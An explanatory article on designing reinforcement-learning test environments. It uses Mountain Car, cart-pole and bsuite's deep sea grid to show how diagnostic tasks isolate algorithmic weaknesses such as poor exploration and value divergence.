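# Designing Test Environments That Expose Known Weaknesses of Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms

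## Learning algorithms, environments and what a test measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Researchers test these programs in simulated worlds called environments, such as video games, models of robots and mazes of a few cells. They use most environments to compare algorithms on a common scale, but they design diagnostic environments so that one specific weakness, and as little else as possible, lowers the score. Suites of diagnostic environments appeared between 2017 and 2020. Many of these environments are grid worlds, in which the program moves between cells one step at a time.

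The agent is the learning algorithm together with the policy it has learned so far. The environment is the simulated world the agent acts in, including its states, actions, rewards and the rules for how states change. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and the calculation of its reward.

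### A four-cell corridor

One simple environment is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move left or right, but moving left from cell 1 leaves it in place. Every move gives a reward of −1. An episode, or one complete run, ends when the agent reaches cell 4. The state is the number of the agent's current cell. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. Always moving right is one policy, and tossing a fair coin to choose each move is another.

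The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms weight later rewards less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The policy "always right" earns −3 with γ = 1 and −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 with γ = 0.9. Discounting with γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, provided the rewards are bounded.

A value function gives, for each state, the return to expect from there onward under a particular policy. With γ = 1 the two corridor policies have these values:

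| Starting cell | Always right | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −12 |
| 2 | −2 | −10 |
| 3 | −1 | −6 |

Each entry depends on its neighbours. Under the coin toss, the value of cell 2 is the reward for one move plus the average of the values of cells 1 and 3: −1 + (−12 − 6)/2 = −10. The Bellman equation expresses this relation between a state's value and the values of its successors, and much of reinforcement learning consists of ways to solve it from experience.

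The corridor is a Markov decision process, which can be written as the tuple (S, A, T, R, p₀, γ). S is the set of states, here the four cells, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state after an action in a given state; in the corridor, every such probability is 0 or 1. R is the reward function, p₀ the distribution of starting states and γ the discount factor. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide the tuple into the dynamics of the world and the task set in it in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a study of reinforcement-learning environments drawn from more than 2,000 publications. A designer can therefore create several tasks in the same corridor by moving the reward. They note that "environment" commonly refers to the whole tuple.

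So far the agent sees its cell number. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of observations Ω and an observation function Φ, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this formalism to study agents that must act on incomplete information. Suppose the corridor's sensor reports only "wall" in cell 1 and "open" in cells 2 and 3. A memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, must treat cells 2 and 3 alike. A policy with memory can tell them apart, because one move right from the wall leads to cell 2 and a second move leads to cell 3. Many current agents learn such a memory with a recurrent neural network, which compresses past observations and actions into a list of numbers that it updates at every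 step.

Moving right is best everywhere in this corridor, so the missing information does not reduce the best attainable return. Hidden information does so only where states that look alike require different actions.

### How the main families learn

Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. After each move it shifts that number a fraction α of the way toward a target:

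Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The first move right from cell 3 changes the estimate for that move to −0.5, the second changes it to −0.75, and further repeats bring it closer to the true value of −1. The estimates for cell 2 build on those for cell 3, so information about the goal spreads backward one cell at a time. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

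A table of estimates works for four cells but not for every possible screen of a video game. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights, often a neural network. In the corridor, one could estimate each cell's value as −w times its distance from the goal, with a single weight w. For "always right", w = 1 fits all three cells exactly. For the coin toss, no single w fits, because the three cells would need weights of 4, 5 and 6. An approximator also spreads each correction to other cells, so a visit to cell 3 now changes the estimate for cell 1. This speeds learning when the two cells are related and harms it when they are not. DQN, the deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

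Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, and each update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average in that state:

θ ← θ + α · advantage(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term points in the direction that raises the probability π(a | s) of the action taken. The advantage is the expected return after that action minus the value of the state. Under the coin-toss policy, moving right has an advantage of +1 in cell 1, +3 in cell 2 and +5 in cell 3, so the learning signal is weakest where the agent starts. A2C, or advantage actor-critic, learns the policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic) that supplies the advantages. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, restrains how far one batch of data can move the policy. These methods also suit continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor. Luo and colleagues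 point out that an algorithm cannot list every such action and compare their values.

Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of rewards. In the simplest version, the algorithm fits a policy to recorded pairs of state and expert action. If the expert always starts in cell 2 and walks right, there is no example for cell 1, and the learner's action there depends on how its approximator extrapolates. Other versions infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then train a policy on it. Preference learning infers the reward from comparisons. For example, a person sees a run of three moves and a run of five and picks the shorter, and the algorithm fits a reward function that scores the chosen run higher. When an agent trained on an inferred reward fails, the fault may lie in the reward or in the policy.

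The families also differ in which policy generates the experience they learn from. On-policy data come from the policy that the algorithm is currently evaluating or improving, while off-policy data come from another policy, such as an older or more exploratory one. The lecture notes *Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C)* contrast DQN, which learns from stored past experience, with A2C, which gathers fresh experience from several copies of the environment running in parallel. Q-learning can use off-policy data because its target uses the estimated value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next. Sarsa, a related on-policy algorithm, uses the estimated value of the next action the agent actually took.

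Training on off-policy data can make value estimates diverge. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w. The data contain only the transition from the first state to the second, with a reward of 0. Suppose w = 10, γ is close to 1 and α = 0.1. The first state looks undervalued, so the update raises w to nearly 11. This also raises the second state's estimate to nearly 22, and the next update takes w to about 12.1. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), so w grows without limit whenever γ exceeds 0.5. On-policy data would limit the growth, because the agent would also have to leave the second state, and the updates made there would eventually lower w. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training the "deadly triad". Instability can be avoided when any two of the three are present without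 the third.

### Ranking, demonstrating and diagnosing

A return is hard to interpret without a comparison, which regret provides. Regret is the best possible policy's return minus the agent's return. In the corridor with γ = 1, the best policy has a return of −3 and the coin toss has a return of −12 on average, so the coin toss has an expected regret of −3 − (−12) = 9. A regret of 0 means no policy could have done better. The comparison needs care when the environment hides information, because a policy that sees the full state may get a higher return than any policy limited to the observations.

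How researchers use such numbers depends on the purpose of the test. To rank algorithms, they need a common task and a common score. In *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced a widely used software library of environments, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues distinguished two such scores, the average return after learning and the time it takes to learn, for instance the number of episodes before the average passes a set threshold. They wanted more weight on the second because extra computation can raise the final score. They also warned that reinforcement learning lacks the hidden test set used in other machine learning, so an algorithm's settings may simply suit the tasks it is tested on.

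Showing that an algorithm can learn a task takes less evidence than showing that it can't. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) set out to show that a system of two simple adaptive elements could learn to balance a pole on a moving cart. One reproducible success is enough to establish this. A failure would have been much weaker evidence that the system couldn't learn the task, since bad settings or too little training could explain it.

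Diagnosing why an agent fails requires an environment that separates one cause from the others. An early example is Baird's counterexample, a seven-state process that Sutton and Barto use to show the danger of off-policy updates. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, which the approximator can represent exactly. The weights still diverge for any positive step size. They diverge even when the algorithm computes exact expected updates for all states at once, which rules out chance as the cause. Changing only how often each state is updated, to match how often the policy being evaluated visits it, guarantees convergence.

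A single average score can rank algorithms without showing why one does better than another. Cliff Walking, another of Sutton and Barto's examples, is a grid world in which the shortest path from start to goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both Sarsa and Q-learning explore by choosing a random action one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the optimal path along the edge, and its random moves sometimes take it over the cliff. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns a longer path farther from the edge, so it collects more reward per episode during training. That ranking is correct for someone choosing an algorithm that must perform well while it explores.

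The same figure is misleading as a diagnosis. Q-learning found the best route and Sarsa did not, but Q-learning scored low because it combined that route with random exploration. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that Q-learning had failed to find the best route. Counting the falls and measuring the return of each learned policy with exploration switched off would reveal the actual cause.

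The problem is no smaller in benchmarks meant to isolate one ability. Tao and colleagues examined simulated robot tasks in which the designer hides either positions or velocities, using 30 independent training runs (seeds). More often than not, agents that saw the full state scored lower than agents with partial information, although the extra information would be expected to help. On the position-only versions of Ant and Walker, two simulated walking bodies, agents with a recurrent network and partial information beat memoryless agents that saw everything. The type of network was a confounder, something other than the ability under test that also changed the score. The number of parallel environments and the width of the network affected scores too. The recurrent agents' handling of hidden information therefore explains at most part of their lead.

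### How classic control tasks became standard

The best-known small environments did not begin as diagnostic tests. The pole-balancing problem of Barto and colleagues built on an earlier task by Donald Michie and Roger Chambers. It was difficult because the system received feedback only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, often long after the decisions responsible. The system had two elements, one that chose the actions and one that learned to predict failure. This was an early form of the actor-critic design behind A2C, and the retrospective *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture* is named after the method rather than the task. The historical notes in Sutton and Barto list later pole-balancing experiments by Charles Anderson in the late 1980s, Connell and Utgoff in 1987, Baird and Klopf in 1993, and Peng in 1995, each with a different learning method.

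In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must back away from a hill before it can climb it. The task goes back to Moore (1990), *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis on robots that build a model of the world from stored experience. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page attributes the task itself to the thesis, but Sutton and Barto say more precisely that Moore studied a similar task and that the version in their book comes from a 1996 paper by Sutton. In that paper, Sutton examined whether value estimates stay reliable when a function approximator replaces the table.

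Both tasks later became textbook examples. Sutton and Barto use pole-balancing to explain returns and Mountain Car to compare settings of Sarsa with function approximation, so students of the field meet them early. Software then made the tasks very easy to run. Brockman and colleagues included classic control tasks in the first release of Gym. It gave them the same interface as Atari games and simulated robots, used version numbers to keep results comparable, and had a public scoreboard for every environment.

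The classic control tasks remain in use because they need few computing resources. *Generative Adversarial Imagination for Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used Mountain Car and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, because a single run on Atari games could take up to 100 gigabytes of memory. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on Gym's successor, recommends the classic control tasks as "quick and simple evaluations for new algorithm implementations", a more modest role than benchmarking. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) still includes cart-pole, with a maximum return of 200, alongside harder simulated robots. Luo and colleagues describe cart-pole and the early grid worlds as toy problems for checking that an algorithm converges. They also observe that researchers often choose environments for their popularity rather than their fit to the research question.

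## What Mountain Car tests and what it leaves untested

Mountain Car has two state variables, three actions and two lines of physics, so a reader can work out by hand what an agent must do to succeed. The standard version, as Gymnasium documents it, limits the car's position x to between −1.2 and 0.6 and its velocity v to between −0.07 and 0.07. At each step the agent chooses an action a: −1 to push left, 1 to push right or 0 to coast. The simulator then updates the velocity and, using the new velocity, the position:

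v ← v + 0.001a − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x ← x + v

A car that hits the left wall, at −1.2, loses all its speed. Every step gives a reward of −1. An episode starts with the car at rest at a uniformly random position between −0.6 and −0.4. It ends when the car reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps, so the worst possible return is −200.

### Why the car must rock

The cosine term represents gravity. It vanishes at the valley floor, x ≈ −0.52, and pulls the car back toward the floor from either side. At full throttle to the right, the engine balances gravity where 0.0025 cos(3x) = 0.001, at x ≈ −0.39. From there until x ≈ 0.39, gravity is stronger than the engine. A car that starts on the floor at full throttle passes the balance point, stops near −0.24 and rolls back, repeating this swing as long as the throttle stays open. Even from −0.6, the most favourable start for constant full throttle, it reaches only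 about −0.15.

In a continuous approximation of the motion, climbing from the valley floor to the goal takes about 0.00166 units of energy per unit of mass. The engine adds 0.001 for each unit of distance the car travels in the direction of the push, so the direct route, which is 1.02 units long, supplies only about 60% of the energy required. The car can gain the rest by also travelling left while the engine pushes left.

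Pushing in the direction of the current velocity is therefore enough. If the agent follows this rule and pushes right whenever the car is at rest, a car starting on the floor swings right to −0.24, then left to the wall, and then over the right-hand hill, in roughly 120 steps. *A General Markov Decision Process Framework for Directly Learning Optimal Control Policies* (2019) counts the task as solved at an average score of −110 and reports that simple linear and nonlinear controllers reach it. The rocking rule, which uses only the sign of the velocity, falls slightly short of that score.

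Mountain Car is simple enough to serve as a reasoning puzzle. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gives Anthropic's language model Claude the environment's rules and a small neural network that fails at the task. Claude must explain the failure and repair the network by editing its weights, without running any code. Success would be weak evidence that a language model can discover the rocking strategy, because textbooks and web pages describe that strategy in detail.

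### Weaknesses that the standard task cannot reveal

The agent observes both position and velocity, which together determine what each action will do, so a memoryless policy can be optimal and the task does not test memory. If the velocity were hidden, as in control tasks with masked variables, an agent could not tell from a position of −0.5 alone whether to push left or right. The standard observation omits only the number of steps left. This can matter if an algorithm treats the 200-step cut-off as a true ending, because it then learns a value of −1 for a state just before the cut-off, however far the car is from the goal.

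Mountain Car's dynamics are deterministic, so from a given start, a fixed list of actions that reaches the goal once will reach it every time, even if the agent ignores its observations. The task therefore doesn't test whether an agent can correct for disturbances such as a gust of wind or a slipping wheel. It also doesn't test how Q-learning handles noisy rewards or transitions. Because Q-learning takes the maximum over several value estimates, such noise tends to make it favour actions that happened to turn out well.

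Training and test episodes also start from the same narrow range, which covers one ninth of the track and a single velocity. A policy can therefore score well even if it would fail from anywhere outside the states it usually visits. The standard test includes no state-distribution shift, in which test states occur with different frequencies than in training or never occurred there. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) starts each evaluation episode from a position and velocity drawn at random from their full ranges. Its scores are not comparable with the usual threshold of −110, because some episodes start with the car close to the goal and already moving toward it. Gymnasium lets users change the bounds of the start range, so a designer could train on one range and test on another.

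The physics also stays the same. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the height and shape of the hills and the strength of gravity among the details that the name "Mountain Car" leaves open. The rocking rule doesn't depend on the values of these quantities, so it would still work if they changed modestly. A policy that had learned to reverse at particular positions might fail after the same changes, even though the two could score alike on the standard hill.

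Finally, the state space is small enough to cover, so an agent seldom has to extrapolate to an unfamiliar state. For its Q-learning experiments, *A General Markov Decision Process Framework for Directly Learning Optimal Control Policies* divides the state space into a 40 × 40 grid. With three actions, the Q-table has 4,800 entries. A hundred full-length episodes provide 20,000 steps, or more than 12 per cell on average, though the car visits some cells far more than others.

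Despite this coverage, Q-learning on this grid scored well below the simple controllers. The grid itself may be one reason. Each cell is 0.045 wide, so a car moving at 0.005 per step can spend nine steps in the same cell while its true state changes. The table then loses information that the environment provides, and a poor score may reflect the designer's grid more than the learning rule.

### Exploration from initial values of zero

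An agent that chooses among the three actions at random will almost never reach the goal within 200 steps, so it will almost always score −200. Its pushes mostly cancel out. Over 200 steps they add about 0.00007 units of energy on average, or 4% of what the climb needs.

Many agents nevertheless find the goal without any special exploration method because their initial value estimates are too high. Every true value in the task is negative, so estimates that start at 0, as in the corridor, are optimistic. When the agent pushes right in a new state, it receives −1 and lowers the estimate for that action. The two untried actions still have estimates of 0, so an agent that always picks the highest estimate tries them next. Once it has lowered all three estimates, any unvisited neighbouring state looks better than the current one. The agent therefore keeps moving away from familiar states until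 it reaches the goal.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1996) shows optimistic initial values driving exploration. The agent's estimates started at 0, and it chose actions at random only to break ties. The paper plots these estimates at step 428, before the agent had reached the goal. The agent used tile coding, which lays several offset grids over the state space, in this case ten grids of 9 × 9 tiles, and estimates a value by adding up one weight from each grid. Each correction changes only the estimates for nearby states, so unvisited regions keep their optimistic values. A neural network's outputs usually start near 0 too, but each correction can also lower its estimates for states the agent has never visited, which weakens the incentive to explore them.

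A small change to the rewards removes this help. If each step gives 0 and the goal gives 1, with a discount factor below 1, the fastest route is still the best, but a failed action keeps its estimate of 0 and looks no worse than an untried one. An agent that breaks ties at random then behaves like the random policy and almost never finds the goal. Success on the standard version is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can explore. Running both reward schemes, or starting the estimates at a low value, would separate the algorithm's own exploration from the effect of optimism. Sutton started the estimates at −100 in his systematic comparison of settings, much closer to the true values in the valley.

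### Delayed reward, and standing still

Mountain Car tests whether an algorithm can learn from delayed reward. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classes it as a sparse-reward task, although the agent receives a reward at every step. The label makes sense because the reward is the same for every action until the car reaches the goal. Every failed episode returns −200, no matter how high the car climbed. Failed episodes alone therefore give a policy-gradient method no evidence that any action is better than average. The car must also move away from the goal before it can reach it, so a method that only reduces the distance at each step gets stuck.

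After a success, the algorithm must work out which earlier actions deserve credit. One tool for this is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states and actions that lets a single outcome correct many estimates. The conventional trace grows each time the agent returns to the same state, which a rocking car does often. Singh and Sutton (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces*, reset the trace to 1 at each visit instead. On Mountain Car, this significantly improved performance and made the results less sensitive to the algorithm's settings. The task worked as a diagnostic environment because the comparison changed one part of the algorithm that is vulnerable to the repeated visits caused by rocking.

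The continuous version poses a different problem. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the agent chooses any force a between −1 and 1, and the engine is 1.5 times as strong as in the discrete version. The goal is at position 0.45, and an episode lasts at most 999 steps. The agent receives a penalty of 0.1a² at each step and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. Even with the stronger engine, the car cannot climb the hill in one run from any of the standard starts.

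In the continuous version, doing nothing returns 0. A policy that pushes a little but never reaches the goal returns less than 0, and full throttle for an entire failed episode returns −99.9. An algorithm that improves its policy in small steps may therefore learn to stop pushing, because doing nothing is a local maximum, where no small change to the policy raises the return. A convergence proof does not rule this out. Paternain, Bazerque and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, prove that their policy-gradient method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the return is zero, but such a point need not be the best policy. In the discrete version, doing nothing lies on a plateau instead, because all failures score the same. The discrete version also penalises time, while the continuous version has no time penalty within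 the limit and penalises gentle pushes over several swings less than full throttle.

### Boyan and Moore against Sutton

In the 1990s, researchers used Mountain Car to investigate the instability of value estimates under function approximation. Boyan and Moore reported frequent failures in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1995). Sutton replied a year later in a paper with the same main title, reporting successes on largely the same tasks with different methods.

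| | Boyan and Moore | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Continuous grid world, grid world with puddles, car on a hill, tic-tac-toe | The same three control tasks, plus a two-link robot |
| Learning | Offline, with a model, on a fixed sample of states | Online, without a model, on the states the agent visited |
| Approximators | Linear and quadratic regression, local regression, neural network | Tile coding |
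| Result on the hill | Local regression converged, the neural network diverged | Good performance |

Boyan and Moore's clearest example is the plain grid world, where the true cost of reaching the goal is 20 − 10x − 10y. A quadratic function can represent this exactly, yet the quadratic estimates diverged. Early in the computation, the correct estimates are flat over most of the square and slope down only near the goal. A quadratic fitted to this shape underestimated the cost in the corner farthest from the goal. The next update then treated that corner as a low-cost destination, which lowered the estimates further, until the policy led away from the goal. Linear regression fit worse at each stage but did reach the right policy after more than 500 iterations, which Boyan and Moore call "lucky" convergence.

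The hill adds a sharp boundary. A car just fast enough to clear the top soon reaches the goal, while a slightly slower one must swing back and try again, so the true value function jumps between neighbouring states. The neural network with 80 hidden units diverged on the hill task. Boyan and Moore don't give equations of motion, so their hill may have differed in detail from Sutton's.

Sutton's agents performed well on all three control tasks. He attributed the difference from Boyan and Moore's results mainly to learning online and to using tile coding instead of mostly global approximators. He made both changes at once, so we cannot tell from his experiments how much each contributed. Local approximation alone is not enough, since Boyan and Moore's local regression diverged in the puddle world. Online learning may have mattered more, because Sutton's agents updated the states that their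 own policy visited, which removes the off-policy part of the "deadly triad".

Boyan and Moore also tested a remedy, Grow-Support, which takes its training values from simulated runs to the goal and adds a state to its training set only after such a run has confirmed the state's cost-to-go. With a neural network on the same hill, it found a policy that was optimal over the states it had added, though it left out 50 near the jump in cost-to-go. This result points more directly to bootstrapping as a source of the divergence. Sutton objected that learning only from actual outcomes gave the worst results in his tests. But his Mountain Car figures average the first 20 episodes of 30 runs, so they measure how fast an agent learns, not whether its estimates eventually settle.

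### The optimal solution of 2026

Researchers had no exact solution from which to calculate regret on Mountain Car until *Chebyshev Policies and the Mountain Car Problem* (Huber, Unger et al., ICML 2026) solved the task analytically, 36 years after Moore's thesis. The optimal control is quite simple, yet modern agents perform much worse.

Their solution led Huber and colleagues to replace the neural network in the policy with a combination of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of functions for approximating curves and surfaces. This reduced regret by a factor of 4.18. It also reduced the number of parameters, by a factor of 268 according to the conference abstract and 277 according to the preprint abstract. The polynomials improved on neural networks when trained with PPO, with the early policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and with augmented random search (ARS), which tries random changes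 to a policy's parameters and moves toward those that raise the return.

The agents' results concern the continuous version, because the return listed for Huber and colleagues is 98.74 and no return in the discrete version can be positive. No policy can return more than 100, so the polynomial policy's regret is at most 1.26. If the factor of 4.18 refers to the same evaluation, the neural networks' regret is at most about 5.3, and their return is at least 94.7. Doing nothing scores 0, so most readers would call that solved, even though the networks' regret is about four times that of a much smaller policy. Finding the optimum for the discrete version is a separate problem, because there the agent minimises time instead of effort.

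### An audit for any benchmark

The questions that expose Mountain Car's limits also apply to other benchmarks. In cart-pole, a pole-balancing task, the agent receives a reward of +1 for each step before the pole falls.

| Question | Mountain Car (discrete) | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Does one observation determine the state? | Yes: position and velocity | Yes: position, velocity, angle and angular velocity |
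| Does chance affect anything after the start? | No | No |
| Do test starts or physics differ from training? | No | No |
| Can training cover the states that matter? | Yes | Largely: a balanced pole stays near upright |
| Do initial values of 0 encourage exploration? | Yes: every reward is −1 | No: every reward is +1 |
| When do returns begin to differ? | At the first success | In the first few episodes |
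| What do simple policies score? | Random: almost always −200; push with the velocity: about −120 | Random: low, because the pole soon falls |
| What can the score not distinguish? | One failure from another | One policy that lasts to the time limit from another |

Cart-pole leaves most of the same weaknesses untested as Mountain Car, but its reward is not delayed. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* classes the reward as dense, although it is again the same at every step until the episode ends. Unlike Mountain Car, cart-pole lets the algorithm compare good and bad episodes from the beginning, because even random policies drop the pole after different numbers of steps. The algorithm needs little exploration, since each episode starts close to the position that the agent must maintain.

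The time limit caps the score, which can hide weaknesses. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests four methods, PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS, which all achieve a perfect normalised score of 1.0 on standard cart-pole. It then evaluates them on 576 variants that combine different pole lengths, cart and pole masses, push strengths and levels of gravity. PPO solves 61% of the variants optimally and TRPO 56%, with DQN third and ARS last. All four struggle on nearly 17%. A variant that no controller could balance would also lower every method's score, so these failures count against the algorithms only where a reference policy, one whose behaviour is already known, can keep the pole up.

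## Turning a known weakness into a small test

The designer of a diagnostic environment starts from one weakness and builds a task around it, rather than auditing an existing task to see which weaknesses it could reveal. Moerland, Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues (2023) built nine small teaching environments in *EduGym*, one for each challenge, because classic tasks such as cart-pole and Mountain Car mix several challenges.

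### From weakness to environment

The designer first describes the weakness precisely enough to test whether an algorithm has it. "Poor exploration" is too vague. A more useful description is that the agent explores by occasionally replacing its preferred action with a random one, so it rarely completes a long sequence of unfamiliar actions.

Candidate weaknesses can come from theory, bug reports or failures on larger tasks. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) automates the search for weaknesses in navigation agents. A language model proposes features of an episode that might explain poor performance, and each feature must pass four checks. It must be defined for at least 95% of the recorded episodes, and it must not correlate too strongly with a feature already accepted. It must also separate episodes on which the agent performs very differently, with thresholds set on 70% of the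 data that still work on the other 30%. Finally, it must add information beyond the features already accepted. A feature that passes all four checks predicts failure but may not cause it, so the designer still has to propose a mechanism.

The mechanism is the chain of events by which the algorithm's own rule lowers its return. An ε-greedy agent, for example, takes a random action with a small probability ε and its preferred action otherwise. If a reward lies behind N unfamiliar actions in a row, the agent must choose all N correctly by chance. Because its random choices are independent, the probability of this shrinks exponentially with N. This mechanism needs only a long sequence of actions with no reward along the way, so the designer can leave out images, realistic physics and chance events.

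The next step is to find the smallest environment in which this mechanism must lower the score. For the exploration example, a row of N junctions is enough. At each junction, one action leads onward and the other leads to a dead end, and the only reward comes after the last junction. A random agent succeeds with probability 2^−N, while a reference policy that knows the route succeeds every time. Calculations like these can show, before anyone trains an agent, that the task is solvable and that the weakness lowers the score substantially.

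The designer should then predict which algorithms will fail. The most informative comparison is between two algorithms that differ only in the suspected part, like the two kinds of eligibility trace that Singh and Sutton compared on Mountain Car. If both fail, the task may be too hard or the code may contain a bug. If both pass, the suspected part isn't limiting performance at that difficulty.

Finally, the test needs a dial, a single number that strengthens the mechanism and changes as little else as possible. In the row of junctions, the dial is N. Every working algorithm should pass at the lowest setting, so passing there rules out many bugs. The higher settings show where each algorithm starts to fail.

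River Swim, an older exploration test, lacks these last refinements. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes it as a chain of six states in a river. Swimming left always succeeds and earns a reward of 5 at the left end. Swimming right earns 10,000 at the right end, but from most states it moves the agent forward only 35% of the time. An agent may therefore fail because it explores badly or because it handles randomness badly. The chain also has a fixed length, so a single score can't show how quickly performance declines as exploration gets harder.

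### Two published sets of criteria

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a library of small experiments from DeepMind. Each experiment targets one or a few capabilities, such as exploration, memory or credit assignment (working out which earlier actions led to a reward). The aims were to collect clear problems that capture key issues in algorithm design and to study how agents behave on them.

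An experiment in bsuite consists of a set of environments, a fixed number of episodes and a fixed analysis that converts the results into a score from 0 to 1. According to the code page, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, each environment records its own results, so researchers can test an agent without rewriting it. The scores depend only on the agent's behaviour in the environment.

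Osband and colleagues compare the experiments to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on individual parts of a program. Suppose an engineer believes that better exploration would help an agent on a large problem, but a change meant to improve exploration doesn't improve the agent's performance. Either the change didn't improve exploration, or exploration wasn't the bottleneck. A cheap exploration test can distinguish the two explanations. In 2019, running all of bsuite with DQN cost less than $6.

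Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, applied the same idea to algorithms that learn from demonstrations or from people's preferences. They argued that existing benchmarks for these algorithms emphasised realism, which made them slow, unreliable and unable to isolate failures. The two projects state their criteria differently:

| What the designer wants | bsuite | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|
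| One weakness per task | Targeted | Isolation |
| Few confounders | Simple | Isolation |
| Low cost | Fast: results in under 30 minutes on a standard processor | Parsimony |
| Enough difficulty to reveal limits | Challenging | Not a criterion |
| Adjustable difficulty | Scalable | Not a criterion, though some tasks allow it |
| A broad range of weaknesses | Not a criterion for individual experiments | Coverage |

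The disagreement over difficulty reflects the different kinds of weakness each project targets. Several DERAIL tasks test for design errors and bugs. An algorithm that mishandles the end of an episode will do so in an environment with three states, so a larger environment adds nothing. Exploration and memory usually decline gradually as tasks grow, so a test at one size could easily miss the point of failure. Moerland and colleagues, whose environments teach students about these gradual effects, also ask for adjustable difficulty, isolation and speed.

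Coverage is a property of the whole suite, which should include many kinds of task. DERAIL's tasks include noisy observations, continuous actions and a changed starting state. Freire and colleagues say that broad coverage gives confidence that an algorithm that passes every task will perform well in general. This is the least reliable criterion, because an algorithm can handle each difficulty alone and still fail when two occur together.

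### The deep sea grid

Deep sea is bsuite's main exploration test and a more careful version of the row of junctions. It is a grid of N × N cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N and each move left gives 0, but an agent that moves right at every step receives an extra reward of 1. The best possible return is therefore 0.99, while an agent that always moves left gets 0.

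An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2^−N per episode. The agent can reach N(N + 1)/2 cells, so the grid stays small even when random search becomes hopeless:

| N | Reachable cells | Average number of random episodes before success | Chance of any success in 10,000 random episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 1,024 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 210 | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 30 | 465 | About 1 billion | About 1 in 100,000 |
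| 50 | 1,275 | About 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 100 billion |

The grid contains little to learn, so the difficulty comes from the search method. At N = 20, an agent can try both actions in every reachable cell with 40 well-chosen episodes.

The small penalty for moving right makes the route even harder to complete for an agent that learns from its immediate rewards. The agent learns in early episodes to prefer left, and then moves right only when it acts at random. The DQN agent in bsuite acted at random 5% of the time, and half of those actions would go right. Once such an agent prefers left everywhere, its chance of completing the route at N = 10 is 0.025¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁶ per episode, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a purely random agent.

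Two other rules remove confounders. The first randomly assigns which of the two actions means "right" in each cell and keeps that assignment fixed. Without this, a neural network that happened to favour action 1 everywhere could solve the task without exploring. The second fixes the episode length, which prevents an agent from gaining or losing reward by ending an episode early.

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with lucky networks in their version of River Swim, where the agent observes its position as a number from 0 to 1. Standard networks often start with higher value estimates for larger inputs. In the usual layout, this favours swimming toward the large reward and makes some algorithms look better than they are. They reversed the numbering, which removed the advantage without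 changing the task.

### How three algorithms scaled on deep sea

Osband and colleagues ran DQN, A2C and Bootstrapped DQN for 10,000 episodes on grids from N = 10 to N = 50. They counted a run as successful if its average regret fell below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N episodes, the number random search would need on average. An agent must collect the reward in roughly a tenth of its episodes to reach this threshold, so one lucky success late in training isn't enough.

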